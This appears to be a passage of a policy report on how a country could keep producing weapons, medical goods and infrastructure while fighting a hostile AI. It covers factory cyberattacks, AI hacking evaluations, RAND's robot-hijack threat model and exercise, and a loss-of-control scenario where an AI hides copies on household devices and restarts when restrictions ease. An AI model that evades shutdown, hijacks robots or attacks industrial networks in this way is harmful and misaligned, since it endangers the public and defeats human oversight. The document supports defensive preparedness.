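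Governments can also change what they ask factories to make. Wheeled vehicles can be replaced quickly partly because civilian firms make similar products, and Ukraine expanded drone production by choosing a weapon it could assemble from commercial parts. A country with a large electronics industry and few missile plants might do better to design a weapon around electronics than to wait for more plants. Civilian industry is a better guide to that kind of production than the output of existing arms factories, as long as the country has enough weapons to survive until the new design works.

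## How cyberattack could stop modern factories

Estimates of replacement time assume that factories can keep running. An intruder can reach a modern plant from anywhere if its computers connect to outside networks, and such intrusions have already stopped car plants, drug plants and metal works for between a day and several weeks. In the best-known cases, the production machines survived, but the companies lost the information they needed to run them.

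### Where a plant depends on software

A factory that makes metal parts might receive orders through a computer system it shares with its customers. Planning software sets the daily production schedule and orders the steel. Engineers send design files to the machine tools, industrial control systems run the furnaces and presses, and robots weld the parts. The machines' manufacturers log in remotely to diagnose faults. A warehouse system prints the labels and books the lorries. All of this needs electricity from a grid that has its own control systems.

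| What fails | When production stops | What people can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | At once | Run essential equipment on generators |
| Industrial control systems | At once, on the machines they run | Use manual controls, where the machine has them |
| Robots | At once, on their own line | Move parts by hand; fast, precise welding is much harder to replace |
| Ordering and scheduling | Within hours or days, as parts run out | Use telephones, paper and spreadsheets |
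| Logistics | Within days, as goods pile up | Write labels and shipping papers by hand |
| Design files | At the next change of product | Use printed or local copies |
| Remote maintenance | At the next serious breakdown | Send a technician |

How long a power cut stops production depends on the plant. A machine shop can usually carry on where it left off once power returns. In an aluminium smelter, a power cut of more than a few hours lets the metal solidify in the cells, and restarting them can take months.

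Office systems matter more than they appear to in the table, because managers who find an intruder in the office network often stop the plant themselves. They can't tell how far the intruder has got, and the office and plant networks are no longer separate. Mischa Beckett of the contractor GDIT, quoted in MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, said that joining industrial systems to office networks had made them more efficient but also brought new risks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found many old systems in sectors such as energy that nobody had meant to connect to the internet, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

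### What real attacks have cost

Most of the figures below come from the companies. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the cost of the attack on Jaguar Land Rover and how many fewer cars the company built each week.

| Attack | Duration | Lost output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya at the shipping company Maersk, 2017 | 10 days to rebuild its computers | About 20% of volume | Up to $300 million |
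| NotPetya at the drug maker Merck, 2017 | More than a month for some products | No figure | About $260 million in sales that year |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Several weeks | Half of output at its extrusion plants at first, 20–30% after a week | About $70 million |
| Toyota's supplier Kojima, 2022 | 1 day | About 13,000 cars | No figure |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | 5 weeks stopped, about 10 until output was normal | About 5,000 cars a week in Britain | £1.9 billion across the British economy |

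NotPetya was a destructive program that the American and British governments blamed on Russia's military. It first spread in Ukraine in June 2017, through an update to a widely used accounting program, and within hours it reached foreign companies with offices there. Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, but its staff kept most of the cargo moving by hand. Manual work was much harder at Merck, which a month after the attack had largely restored packaging but was still not making bulk drug ingredients. It borrowed vaccine doses from an American government stockpile, partly to cover the lost production.

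Criminals locked the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, and demanded payment. Its smelters kept running with extra manual work. The extrusion plants, which press aluminium into shapes, had more trouble because every order has its own specifications. Workers there worked from printed orders, and some retired employees returned to help. Hydro refused to pay and restored its systems from backups.

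Toyota stopped all 14 of its Japanese plants on 1 March 2022 after Kojima, which makes plastic parts for it, found an intruder in its network. Toyota's own factories were in working order, but the two companies could no longer exchange orders normally. Toyota keeps few parts in stock, so it had little to build with. It restarted the plants the next day using a temporary connection to Kojima.

Jaguar Land Rover shut down its systems at the start of September 2025 to contain an attack, and began reopening its plants on 8 October. In the meantime, its suppliers could not sell to it. The Cyber Monitoring Centre counted more than 5,000 affected organizations in Britain, and the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help protect the supply chain.

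A plant that makes nothing for five weeks loses about a tenth of a year's output. That would hurt a country at war, but five weeks is short compared with the American mobilization lag of about two years. To delay a mobilization by a year, an attacker would have to stop the same plants repeatedly or do damage that took far longer to repair.

These cases may still be a poor guide to a war with a hostile AI. Each company recovered while the rest of the economy was working, so it could hire outside specialists, buy new computers and call its suppliers. The criminals had no reason to keep a factory closed once they had been paid or refused, whereas an enemy would. On the other hand, a government at war might accept more risk than a peacetime company to get a plant running sooner.

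### What AI systems can do now

Skilled attackers are scarce, which has limited how many companies they can break into at once. AI systems may be removing that limit. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can hack by having them attack simulated company networks.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these, a 32-step takeover of a small corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It failed at a second, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure did not show that it was bad at attacking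 industrial systems. By May a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete, by how long they would take a human expert. In February it estimated that the length of task models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate it would grow almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, but AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. AISI's longest tasks were too few and too short to measure the newest models well.

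The newest result is from December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a better-protected network whose designers had not built in a way through. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 hours and cost $168.

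Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test's main limitations. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. The network was small, had no real users and lacked one of Windows' usual protections. A setup error also let the models start with more access than AISI had intended. Zero Energy represented a research company's computers, so it had no production line to stop. Even Cooling Tower is one of a set of tests that AISI describes as simulated networks without active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms.

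*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It scored 52 per cent for evasion, compared with 51 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's failure against hardened targets is compatible with AISI's result, since Zero Energy lacked some protections that a fully hardened network would have. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said that AISI's test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organization. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

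There is less evidence on attacks against physical equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports on eight scenarios that the consulting firm Booz Allen ran in its own isolated industrial laboratory. AI models met every objective and moved real machinery, getting from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. These results may overstate the risk to a working factory, because Booz Allen sells cyber defence and a laboratory has no shift supervisor who might notice a machine behaving oddly and switch it off.

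Another vendor, Frenos, tested only whether models could plan attacks on water and power systems. The three best commercial models produced workable plans about 90 per cent of the time, but some plans skipped essential steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. In a real attack on a Mexican water utility in January 2026, intruders used Anthropic's Claude to find monitoring screens but did not reach the operational controls (Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*). That attack came before the models that did best in AISI's tests.

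The best current models can therefore probably get into many poorly defended company networks, and in past attacks that kind of access was often enough to stop production. Nobody has publicly shown that these models can halt a defended factory and keep it halted while its staff try to restart it.

### Robots that share software

Breaking into factories one at a time is slow, even for an AI. An attacker could avoid much of that work by finding a flaw in software that many factories use. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025), by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues at the research organization RAND, warns that a hostile state or a rogue AI could exploit one vulnerability common to many robots and give all of them malicious instructions. A single software update might then put millions of robots under an enemy's control.

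The count of robots covers self-driving vehicles, drones and mobile robots, such as those that carry goods around warehouses. It excludes the robotic arms that weld car bodies, which can do much less harm because they can't leave their stations. To disrupt weapons production, though, an attacker would only need to stop the arms. The argument about shared software also applies to these arms if many plants buy them from the same few makers.

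In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a single faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the computers in person, which took days.

Vermeer and colleagues recommend building robots for particular jobs, with no more strength, movement or computing power than the job needs. A general-purpose humanoid is more useful to its owner, but also to anyone who hijacks it. They also suggest that mobile robots accept updates only by cable, at an authorized charging station. This would make hijacking by radio harder, but it would not help if the maker's own update were corrupt, as the accounting software update was in NotPetya. Updating a few robots first and watching them for some days would protect better against that, but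 it would leave the rest exposed for longer to any flaw the update was meant to fix.

### How factories could keep working

Manual operation has the best record. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within about six hours by driving to the substations and working the switches. They ran parts of the grid by hand for months afterwards because the attack had also disabled control equipment. Ukraine's utilities still had the switches and people who knew how to use them, but a plant designed around robots may have neither. Vermeer and colleagues point out that people with repair skills could be scarce if robots had taken over that work.

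Older machines help protect a factory from cyberattack only if they are isolated from networks. Nobody can hack a lathe with no computer in it, and a computer-controlled lathe with no network connection is hard to reach remotely. But an old controller connected to the office network is among the easiest targets, because it may be impossible to update. The NCSC advises organizations to take such systems offline if they can't monitor or repair them (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*). For a factory, this usually means carrying files and orders by hand, which reduces daily output somewhat but might save the plant in a crisis.

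Spare controllers shorten repairs when an attack has ruined the originals, provided the plant also has a clean copy of each one's program. But an identical spare has the same security flaw as the original, so engineers would have to block the intruder's access before installing it.

Variety avoids this problem, because no single flaw can stop all of ten factories that use ten different control systems. This used to be a strong defence because skilled people needed weeks or months to study each system. It looks weaker if an AI model can work through an unfamiliar network in 15 hours. At the $168 per attempt that AISI measured, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000. Real factories vary far more than copies of one test network and would cost more to attack, but cost is unlikely to stop a hostile AI that has its own computers.

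Defenders can use the same models. AISI and the NCSC said in March 2026 that AI can scan systems for weaknesses, test which ones an intruder could exploit and help detect attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Defenders also already know their own networks and can look for flaws before a war begins.

Fixing the flaws is slower in a factory than in an office. The NCSC now wants organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, but a plant may have to halt production to install a fix. At the event MeriTalk covered, Walid Dimachkie of the security company Appgate warned that automatic repairs could interrupt a vital process, such as the supply of clean water to a military base. A country fighting a hostile AI would also have to decide which of its own AI systems to trust with access to its factories. AI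 therefore seems likely to help well-run plants with modern equipment more than the small suppliers they depend on. Cancian and colleagues' warning about weak cyber defences at civilian firms applies to those suppliers, and Toyota's lost day shows how much a single supplier can matter.

### Cyberattack compared with bombing

A software attack can reach thousands of sites in the same hour, whereas a bomber can attack only one place at a time. Adding another site to a software attack takes almost no extra effort. Recovery would be harder than the experience of single companies suggests, because all the victims would need the same specialists at the same time.

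Suppose a country has 500 recovery teams, each of which can get one factory running in ten days. If an attack stops 50 factories, all of them reopen after ten days. If it stops 5,000, the last ones reopen after 100 days, and the average factory is shut for 55 days. Factories that can restart under manual operation, without a team, would shorten the queue for the others, so manual operation is more useful in a widespread attack than in an isolated one.

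A software attack usually leaves less to repair at each site than bombing does. The building, tools and workers are normally still there, and the plant can restart as soon as it has clean computers and its data. But some software attacks damage equipment. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, is thought to have destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by changing how fast they spun. In 2014 the German government reported that hackers had caused massive damage at a steelworks by preventing a furnace from shutting down properly. Attacks like these require detailed knowledge of a particular plant, and many machines have mechanical safety devices that software cannot override.

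Cyberattacks depend more on surprise than bombing raids do, because once factories start failing, others can disconnect their networks and engineers can study how the intruder got in. German fuel plants had no such defence against Allied bombers, which could keep returning to Leuna. An AI could also keep attacking if it found new flaws as quickly as people fixed the old ones. This is more plausible than it was a year earlier, because the Astra models found routes that AISI had not planned.

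A hostile AI might not want to destroy factories that it still needed or hoped to take over, as Germany took over French industry. This is a good reason to expect few attacks that wreck machinery, but the AI would have less reason to avoid temporary shutdowns, which would stop arms production and leave the plant usable later. The AI might have a stronger reason to spare the electricity supply. A general blackout would stop more factories than any other single attack, but it would also cut power to the data centres and chip plants the AI depended on.

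## What a defence against a hostile AI would need to produce

A country would need spare controllers and transformers to recover from sabotage, respirators and vaccines to contain an engineered epidemic, and interceptors and ammunition to fight drones. Few factories could switch between these goods, so a government would have to know how the AI was attacking before it could decide what to order.

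### Sabotage through networks

After most cyberattacks, a factory mainly needs clean computers and access to its data. If the attack also ruined equipment, the country would need new industrial controllers, and secure radios to organize repairs while telephones and the internet were unreliable. It might also need large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity on its way from power stations to cities.

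Transformers would probably take the longest to replace. The average wait for one rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. By mid-2025 the firm's averages were 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 for those that connect power stations to the grid, according to Power Magazine. pv magazine USA (2026) reported that by May 2026 the largest units took up to four years, partly because data centre builders were competing for them. Wood Mackenzie expected imports to make up about 80 per cent of American supply in 2025, so damage from an attack on several countries at once would be especially hard to repair.

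These are peacetime waits, and a government could shorten some of them by taking over other customers' orders. Most intrusions so far have also left heavy electrical equipment intact. The output of controllers and secure radios is much less well documented. Controllers contain chips, and the chip shortage of 2021 delayed products as different as cars and medical devices, so a large order could take many months even if the factories were working.

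### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND designed to find out what American officials would want in such a crisis. RAND ran it four times in 2025, each time with ten to sixteen players acting as the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Each session had two turns and lasted two hours.

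In the first turn, an unknown attacker had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

Players cared most about who was behind the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for war, perhaps over Taiwan. If it was an AI, they wanted China's help locking down networks. They didn't think they could do both. That judgment would also affect production, because a government that wrongly blamed China might spend its first months ordering anti-ship missiles.

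In every session, players wanted to shut down particular infected machines, but they did not know which were vulnerable or whether the government could get companies to switch them off. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. They also wanted a way to attack the AI, with ideas ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In one session, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the communications they needed to organize any of this. They thought the government had neither a detailed plan for such an attack nor the means to carry one out.

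An exercise like this can reveal gaps that experienced people notice when they have to make decisions. It can't show how likely the attack is or whether the measures the players asked for would work, because RAND wrote the scenario in advance and nobody played the AI. RAND also told the players in the second turn who was responsible, so the exercise doesn't show how long it would take to identify the attacker. About two thirds of the 50 players were analysts rather than current or former officials. The players discussed what kinds of capability they lacked, but not how many radios or controllers the country would need.

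Officials in Europe found similar gaps in a different scenario, in which the attackers were criminals using a government-backed AI model. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The officials had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. This suggests that the American players' difficulties did not come only from the rogue-AI scenario, although RAND's European branch helped to design these sessions too.

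### If networks or power had to go off

A government might have to shut down its own infrastructure to stop a hostile AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts the options by how much damage they would do. The mildest options affect at most one data centre. More serious incidents would justify cutting networks and shutting down large amounts of computing. As a last resort, a government would turn off power and production over a wide area, which Gruetzemacher expects would disrupt food, water and medicine for billions of people.

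Such a shutdown might have to last a long time. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides copies of itself on household devices and restarts when it detects that restrictions are easing. He therefore wants governments to remove the threat completely before they restore service. The surest method he describes is to replace all the network and computing equipment, but he doubts any government would choose this unless the damage was already extreme. Replacement would require chips and network hardware on a scale no emergency programme has attempted.

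He recommends preparing supplies of food, medicine and power in advance. A shutdown of even a few days could badly disrupt supply chains, so leaders would be more willing to order one if they knew people could live through it. He also thinks this preparation might deter an AI from attempting a takeover, but that is speculative because it depends on how the AI would weigh its chances.

He considers food the easiest place to begin because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he says no state has acted on their findings. That may be true, but Switzerland and Finland, for example, already keep months of staple foods in reserve for other emergencies. The food would also have to be distributed without computers, which would require fuel, generators for the fuel pumps, and staff who can run deliveries on paper.

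### Pandemic production in 2020 and 2021

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best recent evidence on how fast countries can surge production of medical goods. Early in the pandemic there was a shortage of respirators, which seal to the face and filter the air. The usual disposable respirator in the United States, the N95, blocks 95 per cent of airborne particles. By April 2020 the federal stockpile was sending out its last protective equipment, as Biesecker (2020) reported in *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty*.

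The manufacturer 3M started to raise output in January. It had been making 22 million N95s a month in the United States, according to MassDevice. Star Tribune's *3M says it's on track with N95 production goals* gives 35 million a month in March, over 50 million later that year and a planned 95 million in the autumn. 3M later confirmed it had reached 95 million. If it did so on schedule in October, output doubled about every 4.3 months, far faster than American shell production has since 2022. But 3M was adding lines for a product it already made, and the stockpile had run out after only the first of these increases.

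3M (2020) announced its government contracts on 7 May. The larger contract paid for another 26 million masks a month starting in October, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Awards $126 Million Contract to 3M, Increasing Production of N95 Masks*, so the new capacity took at least five months to arrive.

Buyers who could not wait often got poor goods. *Personal Protective Equipment & Durable Medical Equipment*, from the American health department's preparedness office (ASPR), reports that about 60 per cent of more than 780 imported respirators tested below American standards. No Labels, an advocacy group, blames the bottleneck in testing for the virus on shortages of swabs and chemical reagents, which export restrictions and factory closures made worse.

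Britain's ventilator programme reached its target after the first emergency passed. The health service began with 9,100 mechanical ventilators, according to HFMA's *Ventilator stockpile means NHS is well prepared*. The National Audit Office found that the government had added only 1,800 by the mid-April peak in hospital admissions and missed its target of 18,000 for the end of that month. The total reached about 24,000 by the end of June and 30,000 in early August. No patient is known to have gone without a ventilator, but only because far fewer people needed one than the worst forecasts suggested.

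A parliamentary committee said the government had lost "a crucial month" because it had no plan for finding more equipment (WiredGov, *Government “lost a crucial month” in “underprepared, slow” ventilators response*, 2020). An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said expanding production of existing designs had worked better than inventing new ones.

Vaccines took longer because nobody could make them until scientists had identified the virus. Chinese researchers published its genome in January 2020, and in December Britain authorized the first vaccine to have completed large trials. Governments shortened the wait by placing orders and paying for factories before they knew which vaccines would work. Even so, Pfizer halved its delivery target for 2020 to 50 million doses, and a Baltimore factory ruined about 15 million doses of another vaccine by mixing up ingredients. Health workers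 had given roughly nine billion doses worldwide by the end of 2021, almost two years after the genome was published.

A deliberate attack could be harder to survive than COVID-19. ALLFED's *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) cites an analysis of a disease as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza. Indoor workers would need better protection against it than N95s provide, such as reusable respirators with a rubber-like facepiece and replaceable filters.

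### How long essential workers would wait for respirators

Suppose such an attack hit the United States, and the government wanted to protect the people who keep food, power and health care running. *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, counts about 50 million of these workers and gives the size of the federal N95 stockpile in 2022. The Alliance for American Manufacturing, an industry group, gives total American N95 output in late 2020. This example assumes that N95s would protect the workers well enough.

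| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 50 million | Estimate |
| N95s per worker | 1 a day | Assumption |
| Need | 1.5 billion a month | Calculation |
| Stock at the start | 540 million | 2022 figure |
| Output at the start | 150 million a month | Assumption: the late 2020 rate, all for these workers |
| Growth in output | Doubles every 4.3 months | Assumption: as at 3M in 2020 |
| Stock runs out | Day 12 | Calculation |
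| Output meets the need | Week 62 | Calculation |

Workers would therefore be short of respirators for about 60 weeks. Even this estimate may be optimistic, because it requires output to grow tenfold in little more than a year. At a National Academies workshop, Tinglong Dai said that the United States could not raise production of protective equipment 20-fold even over a year, because it lacked people who knew how. A manufacturer at the same workshop described shortages of raw materials, floor space and staff to assemble products by hand (National Academies). An epidemic would also keep workers at home, and the Federation of American Scientists cites a government projection that up to 40 per cent of staff would be absent in an extreme pandemic.

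The result depends heavily on how long each mask lasts. If workers wore each one for five days, they would need only 300 million a month. Output would reach that level in 4.3 months, and the stockpile would cover the whole shortfall until then. But reused masks often leak around the edges, so wearing them this long would cause some additional infections.

Reusable respirators avoid this trade-off, because a worker can use one for thousands of shifts. *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 58 million would protect American essential workers for 150 days, allowing for some loss and damage. At $20 to $40 each, they would cost $1.2 billion to $2.3 billion. If the country waited until an attack to order them, the last worker would get one after about 72 weeks, assuming manufacturers took five months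 to install production lines and then made five million a month.

### A force of drones and robots

A country would need interceptors, jammers and ammunition to defend against drones. American factories make about 600 Patriot interceptors a year, while Russia makes roughly 10,000 long-range drones and decoys a month. If a hostile AI launched drones at that rate and the defenders fired one Patriot at each, they would use up a year's output in two days. A year's output at the planned rate of 2,000 would last six days. Most of the defence would therefore have to come from guns and cheap interceptors, including small drones that ram other drones.

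Jammers might help less than they do in Ukraine, because a drone that could steer and choose targets with an onboard computer would not need the radio link that jammers cut. Little reliable information exists on how many jammers any country makes, and a government might want to know more about the AI's drones before ordering many jammers.

Some of the robots might be civilian machines that the AI had hijacked. People could then disable them with switches or tools, without waiting for new weapons. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise disagreed about asking the public to do this, because people might destroy machines that the country would need to recover.

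### When to stockpile and when to surge

A stockpile is available at once, but a country has to buy it again every few years if the goods expire. Spare production capacity takes time to bring into use but can supply a long emergency. ASPR describes stockpiles as a way to give manufacturers time to expand, so a country can use both.

The 3M contract gives a rough idea of the relative cost of idle capacity and a stockpile. The government paid $126 million for a capacity of 26 million masks a month, or about $4.8 million for each million masks of monthly capacity. Assuming the lines last ten years, that is about $480,000 a year before maintenance. A million N95s cost about $1 million and many last five years, according to CDC's *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile*, so keeping that many in stock costs about $200,000 a year before storage. On these figures, idle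 capacity is cheaper than a stockpile if the emergency would use more than about two and a half months of the lines' output. The country would still need a stock to last until the lines were running.

Choosing a better product can matter more than choosing between storage and production capacity. A 150-day supply of N95s for 50 million workers would be 7.5 billion masks and would cost about $1.5 billion a year to keep in date. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that reusable respirators would cost around $3 per worker a year, or $150 million a year for all 50 million, and they would take up 1.5 per cent of the warehouse space that the N95s need.

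For the other goods, the choice between stockpiling and keeping spare production capacity depends mainly on how long they take to make and how long they stay useful. Large transformers take years to build and last for decades, so spares are worth storing, though many are designed for a particular site. Patriot interceptors also have long lead times and keep for years. Small drones can become obsolete within months, so spare assembly capacity is more valuable than a large stock. A vaccine against an unknown disease cannot be stockpiled, but the vials, ingredients and factories for making one can be ready.

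Everyday goods are cheaper to store because hospitals and shops can use or sell the oldest stock before it expires. Governments can also pay manufacturers for the right to buy a set amount quickly in an emergency. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a "virtual" reserve but warns that workers might face infection before the goods arrive.

Both approaches need money even in years without an emergency. IndustryWeek's *There Are Better Ways to Build a Domestic PPE Supply Chain* reports that small American firms that began making protective equipment during the pandemic could not stay in business afterwards. Some states bought masks in 2020 and threw them out when they expired. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) found that the federal health department's stockpile plans did not explain the risks of holding less than the recommended amounts.

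## How fast AI-run industry could grow

An AI-run industry could build its own workers, so its growth would depend on how fast its factories, mines and power stations could produce more of themselves. Estimates of that speed are calculated from data about today's human-run industry. The most detailed are in Binder's 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He begins by assuming that machines can do every job but production methods otherwise stay the same.

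### One kind of factory

Imagine an economy with a single kind of factory, which makes everything needed to build and run more factories. The economy has $100 million of buildings, machines and robots, and makes $100 million of goods a year. It uses $40 million of those goods as materials and power, and another $10 million to replace equipment that wears out. If the owner puts the remaining $50 million into new factories, the economy grows at a rate of 0.5 a year. The new factories help build the next ones, so growth compounds, and the economy doubles in ln 2 / 0.5 years, or about 17 months.

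Running factories for longer hours speeds up growth a great deal. If the factory ran twice as long each week, it could make the same $100 million of goods with only $50 million of equipment. Materials would still cost $40 million, but replacing equipment would cost only $5 million if machines age with time rather than use, as Binder assumes. That would leave the owner $55 million a year to add to the $50 million of equipment. At that growth rate, 1.1 per year, the economy would double in under eight months.

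### Many industries at once

Real industries need different goods from one another, so Binder uses American input-output tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries in the form he uses. Government records of the buildings and equipment in each industry supply the rest. He looks for the largest growth rate g that the economy can sustain, which satisfies

(I − A − D)x = gKx

- x lists the yearly output of every industry, in dollars.
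- A is the input-output table, which gives the goods that each industry uses up per dollar of its output.
- D is a similar table of the goods that replace worn-out buildings and equipment each year.
- K is a table of the buildings and equipment that each industry must have in place, per dollar of yearly output.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, so Ix is total output.

The left side is what remains of each good after industries use up their materials and replace worn-out equipment. The right side is the new equipment they must install to grow at rate g. The two sides must be equal for every good, and this determines both the relative sizes of the industries and the growth rate.

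For example, suppose an economy has two industries, materials and machines, and each dollar of machines contains 50 cents of materials. Making $1 of materials a year requires $1 of machines in place, and making $1 of machines a year requires 50 cents of them. If nothing wears out, the economy should make $1 of materials for every $2 of machines. Making those amounts each year requires $2 of machines and adds another $2, so the growth rate g is 1 per year and the economy doubles in about eight months. With more mines and fewer machine shops, it would have materials it could not use and would grow more slowly until it had built the missing shops.

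### What it costs to replace the workers

Binder adds two industries to the tables, one making robots and one running data centres. Every industry buys computing to replace all its workers, and also buys robot bodies to replace those who do physical work. He assumes that a mass-produced body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers, since it can work day and night. For computing, he uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the processing power needed to match a human brain. On that estimate, one $425,000 unit of data centre replaces more than a hundred workers, but plausible estimates of the brain's processing power span a factor of 10,000.

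The estimated doubling time is not very sensitive to guesses about the cost of robots and computing, because robots and computers are a small part of the equipment in a heavy industrial economy. With plants staffed around the clock, the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18 if robots and computing both cost ten times as much.

The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times in months. Each row adds a cost to the row above it.

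| Included in the model | Current hours | Staffed around the clock | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

No factory could reach the figures in the last column, because machines need to cool and cutting tools need changing, but Binder expects robots to get closer to them than human shifts do. He therefore estimates a doubling time of 9 to 14 months before accounting for consumption. Results for other rich countries are similar. With free labour and current hours, doubling times range from about a year in France to 1.8 years in Germany, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data he considers unreliable.

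Consumption slows growth because goods that people use up can't build factories. In the last row, people weigh their own consumption against faster growth, which cuts the growth rate by nearly half. Binder has also given a figure of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, but that figure probably leaves out some of the delays and costs in the table. A hostile AI would have no households to supply unless it depended on people. But making weapons would slow its growth in the same way as making consumer goods, because weapons can't build factories either.

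### Delays and energy

Construction delays matter more the faster an economy grows. In a one-factory economy where new equipment takes L years to start working, the growth rate satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL)

where a is the growth rate with no delay. If a is 1, the economy doubles in about 8 months with no delay and in 15 months with a one-year delay. Doubling a to 2 while keeping that delay brings the doubling time down only to 10 months. Better machines therefore help less and less unless builders also become quicker.

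Binder's figures assume average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders commit materials gradually, so Binder counts a factory that takes six months to build as a delay of about three months. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If the average delay were two years for buildings and zero for equipment, the growth rate with plants staffed around the clock would fall from 0.79 to 0.49, before accounting for the extra mining and energy costs.

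Energy is the largest physical difficulty Binder identifies. Building enough equipment for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Switching entirely to solar power with batteries, at the costs he expects in 2030, would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, again excluding construction delays. That calculation includes only four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed with a reader who objected that this was not nearly enough. A solar-powered economy would therefore grow more slowly than he calculated, unless there were a cheaper way to supply power at night and in winter.

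Metals seem less likely to limit growth. Binder estimates that mining poorer copper ore would take twice as much equipment per tonne in an economy five times larger, and about 3.3 times as much in one ten times larger. Metal mining is such a small part of the economy that even these increases would barely change the growth rate. Aluminium could also replace copper in most electrical uses.

### Different methods of production

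Current production methods suit an economy where people are expensive and equipment lasts for decades. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers how fast an AI-run industry could grow if it switched to methods that suited it better but required no new inventions. His central range for the doubling time is four to eight months.

He is most confident about removing what exists only for human workers, such as offices and payroll systems. With plants staffed around the clock, that alone shortens the doubling time from about 12 months to 9 or 10. Further gains come from running every plant more like the best ones and from building cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a lathe that lasts 30 years is a poor investment if the economy will be thousands of times larger before it wears out.

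Binder also finds that older production methods would often allow faster growth. The growth rate he calculates from American tables has more than halved since 1947, because manufacturers have spent decades replacing workers with machinery. If robot labour were nearly free, a 1947 steel mill that used many workers and little equipment could be the better choice. This comparison is less reliable, because goods have changed so much that he can match only 97 of the 398 industries with any of the older tables. People also ran the original factories, and nobody has tested whether robots could run them as well.

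### Starting from today's economy

All of these rates apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth, which no existing economy has. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of American output but would make up 17 per cent in that mix, and construction would rise from about 5 per cent to 20 per cent. Before it could grow at these rates, an AI-run industry would have to build the machine shops that build everything else.

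Binder gives a simplified formula for how long this would take. The existing economy produces a constant amount Y each year and sends a share s of it to the AI-run industry, which reinvests everything it makes. After t years that industry has capital worth (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1). It needs capital of kY to match the existing economy's output, where k is the value of capital per dollar of yearly output. Setting the two equal gives the time for total output to double:

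T = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/s)

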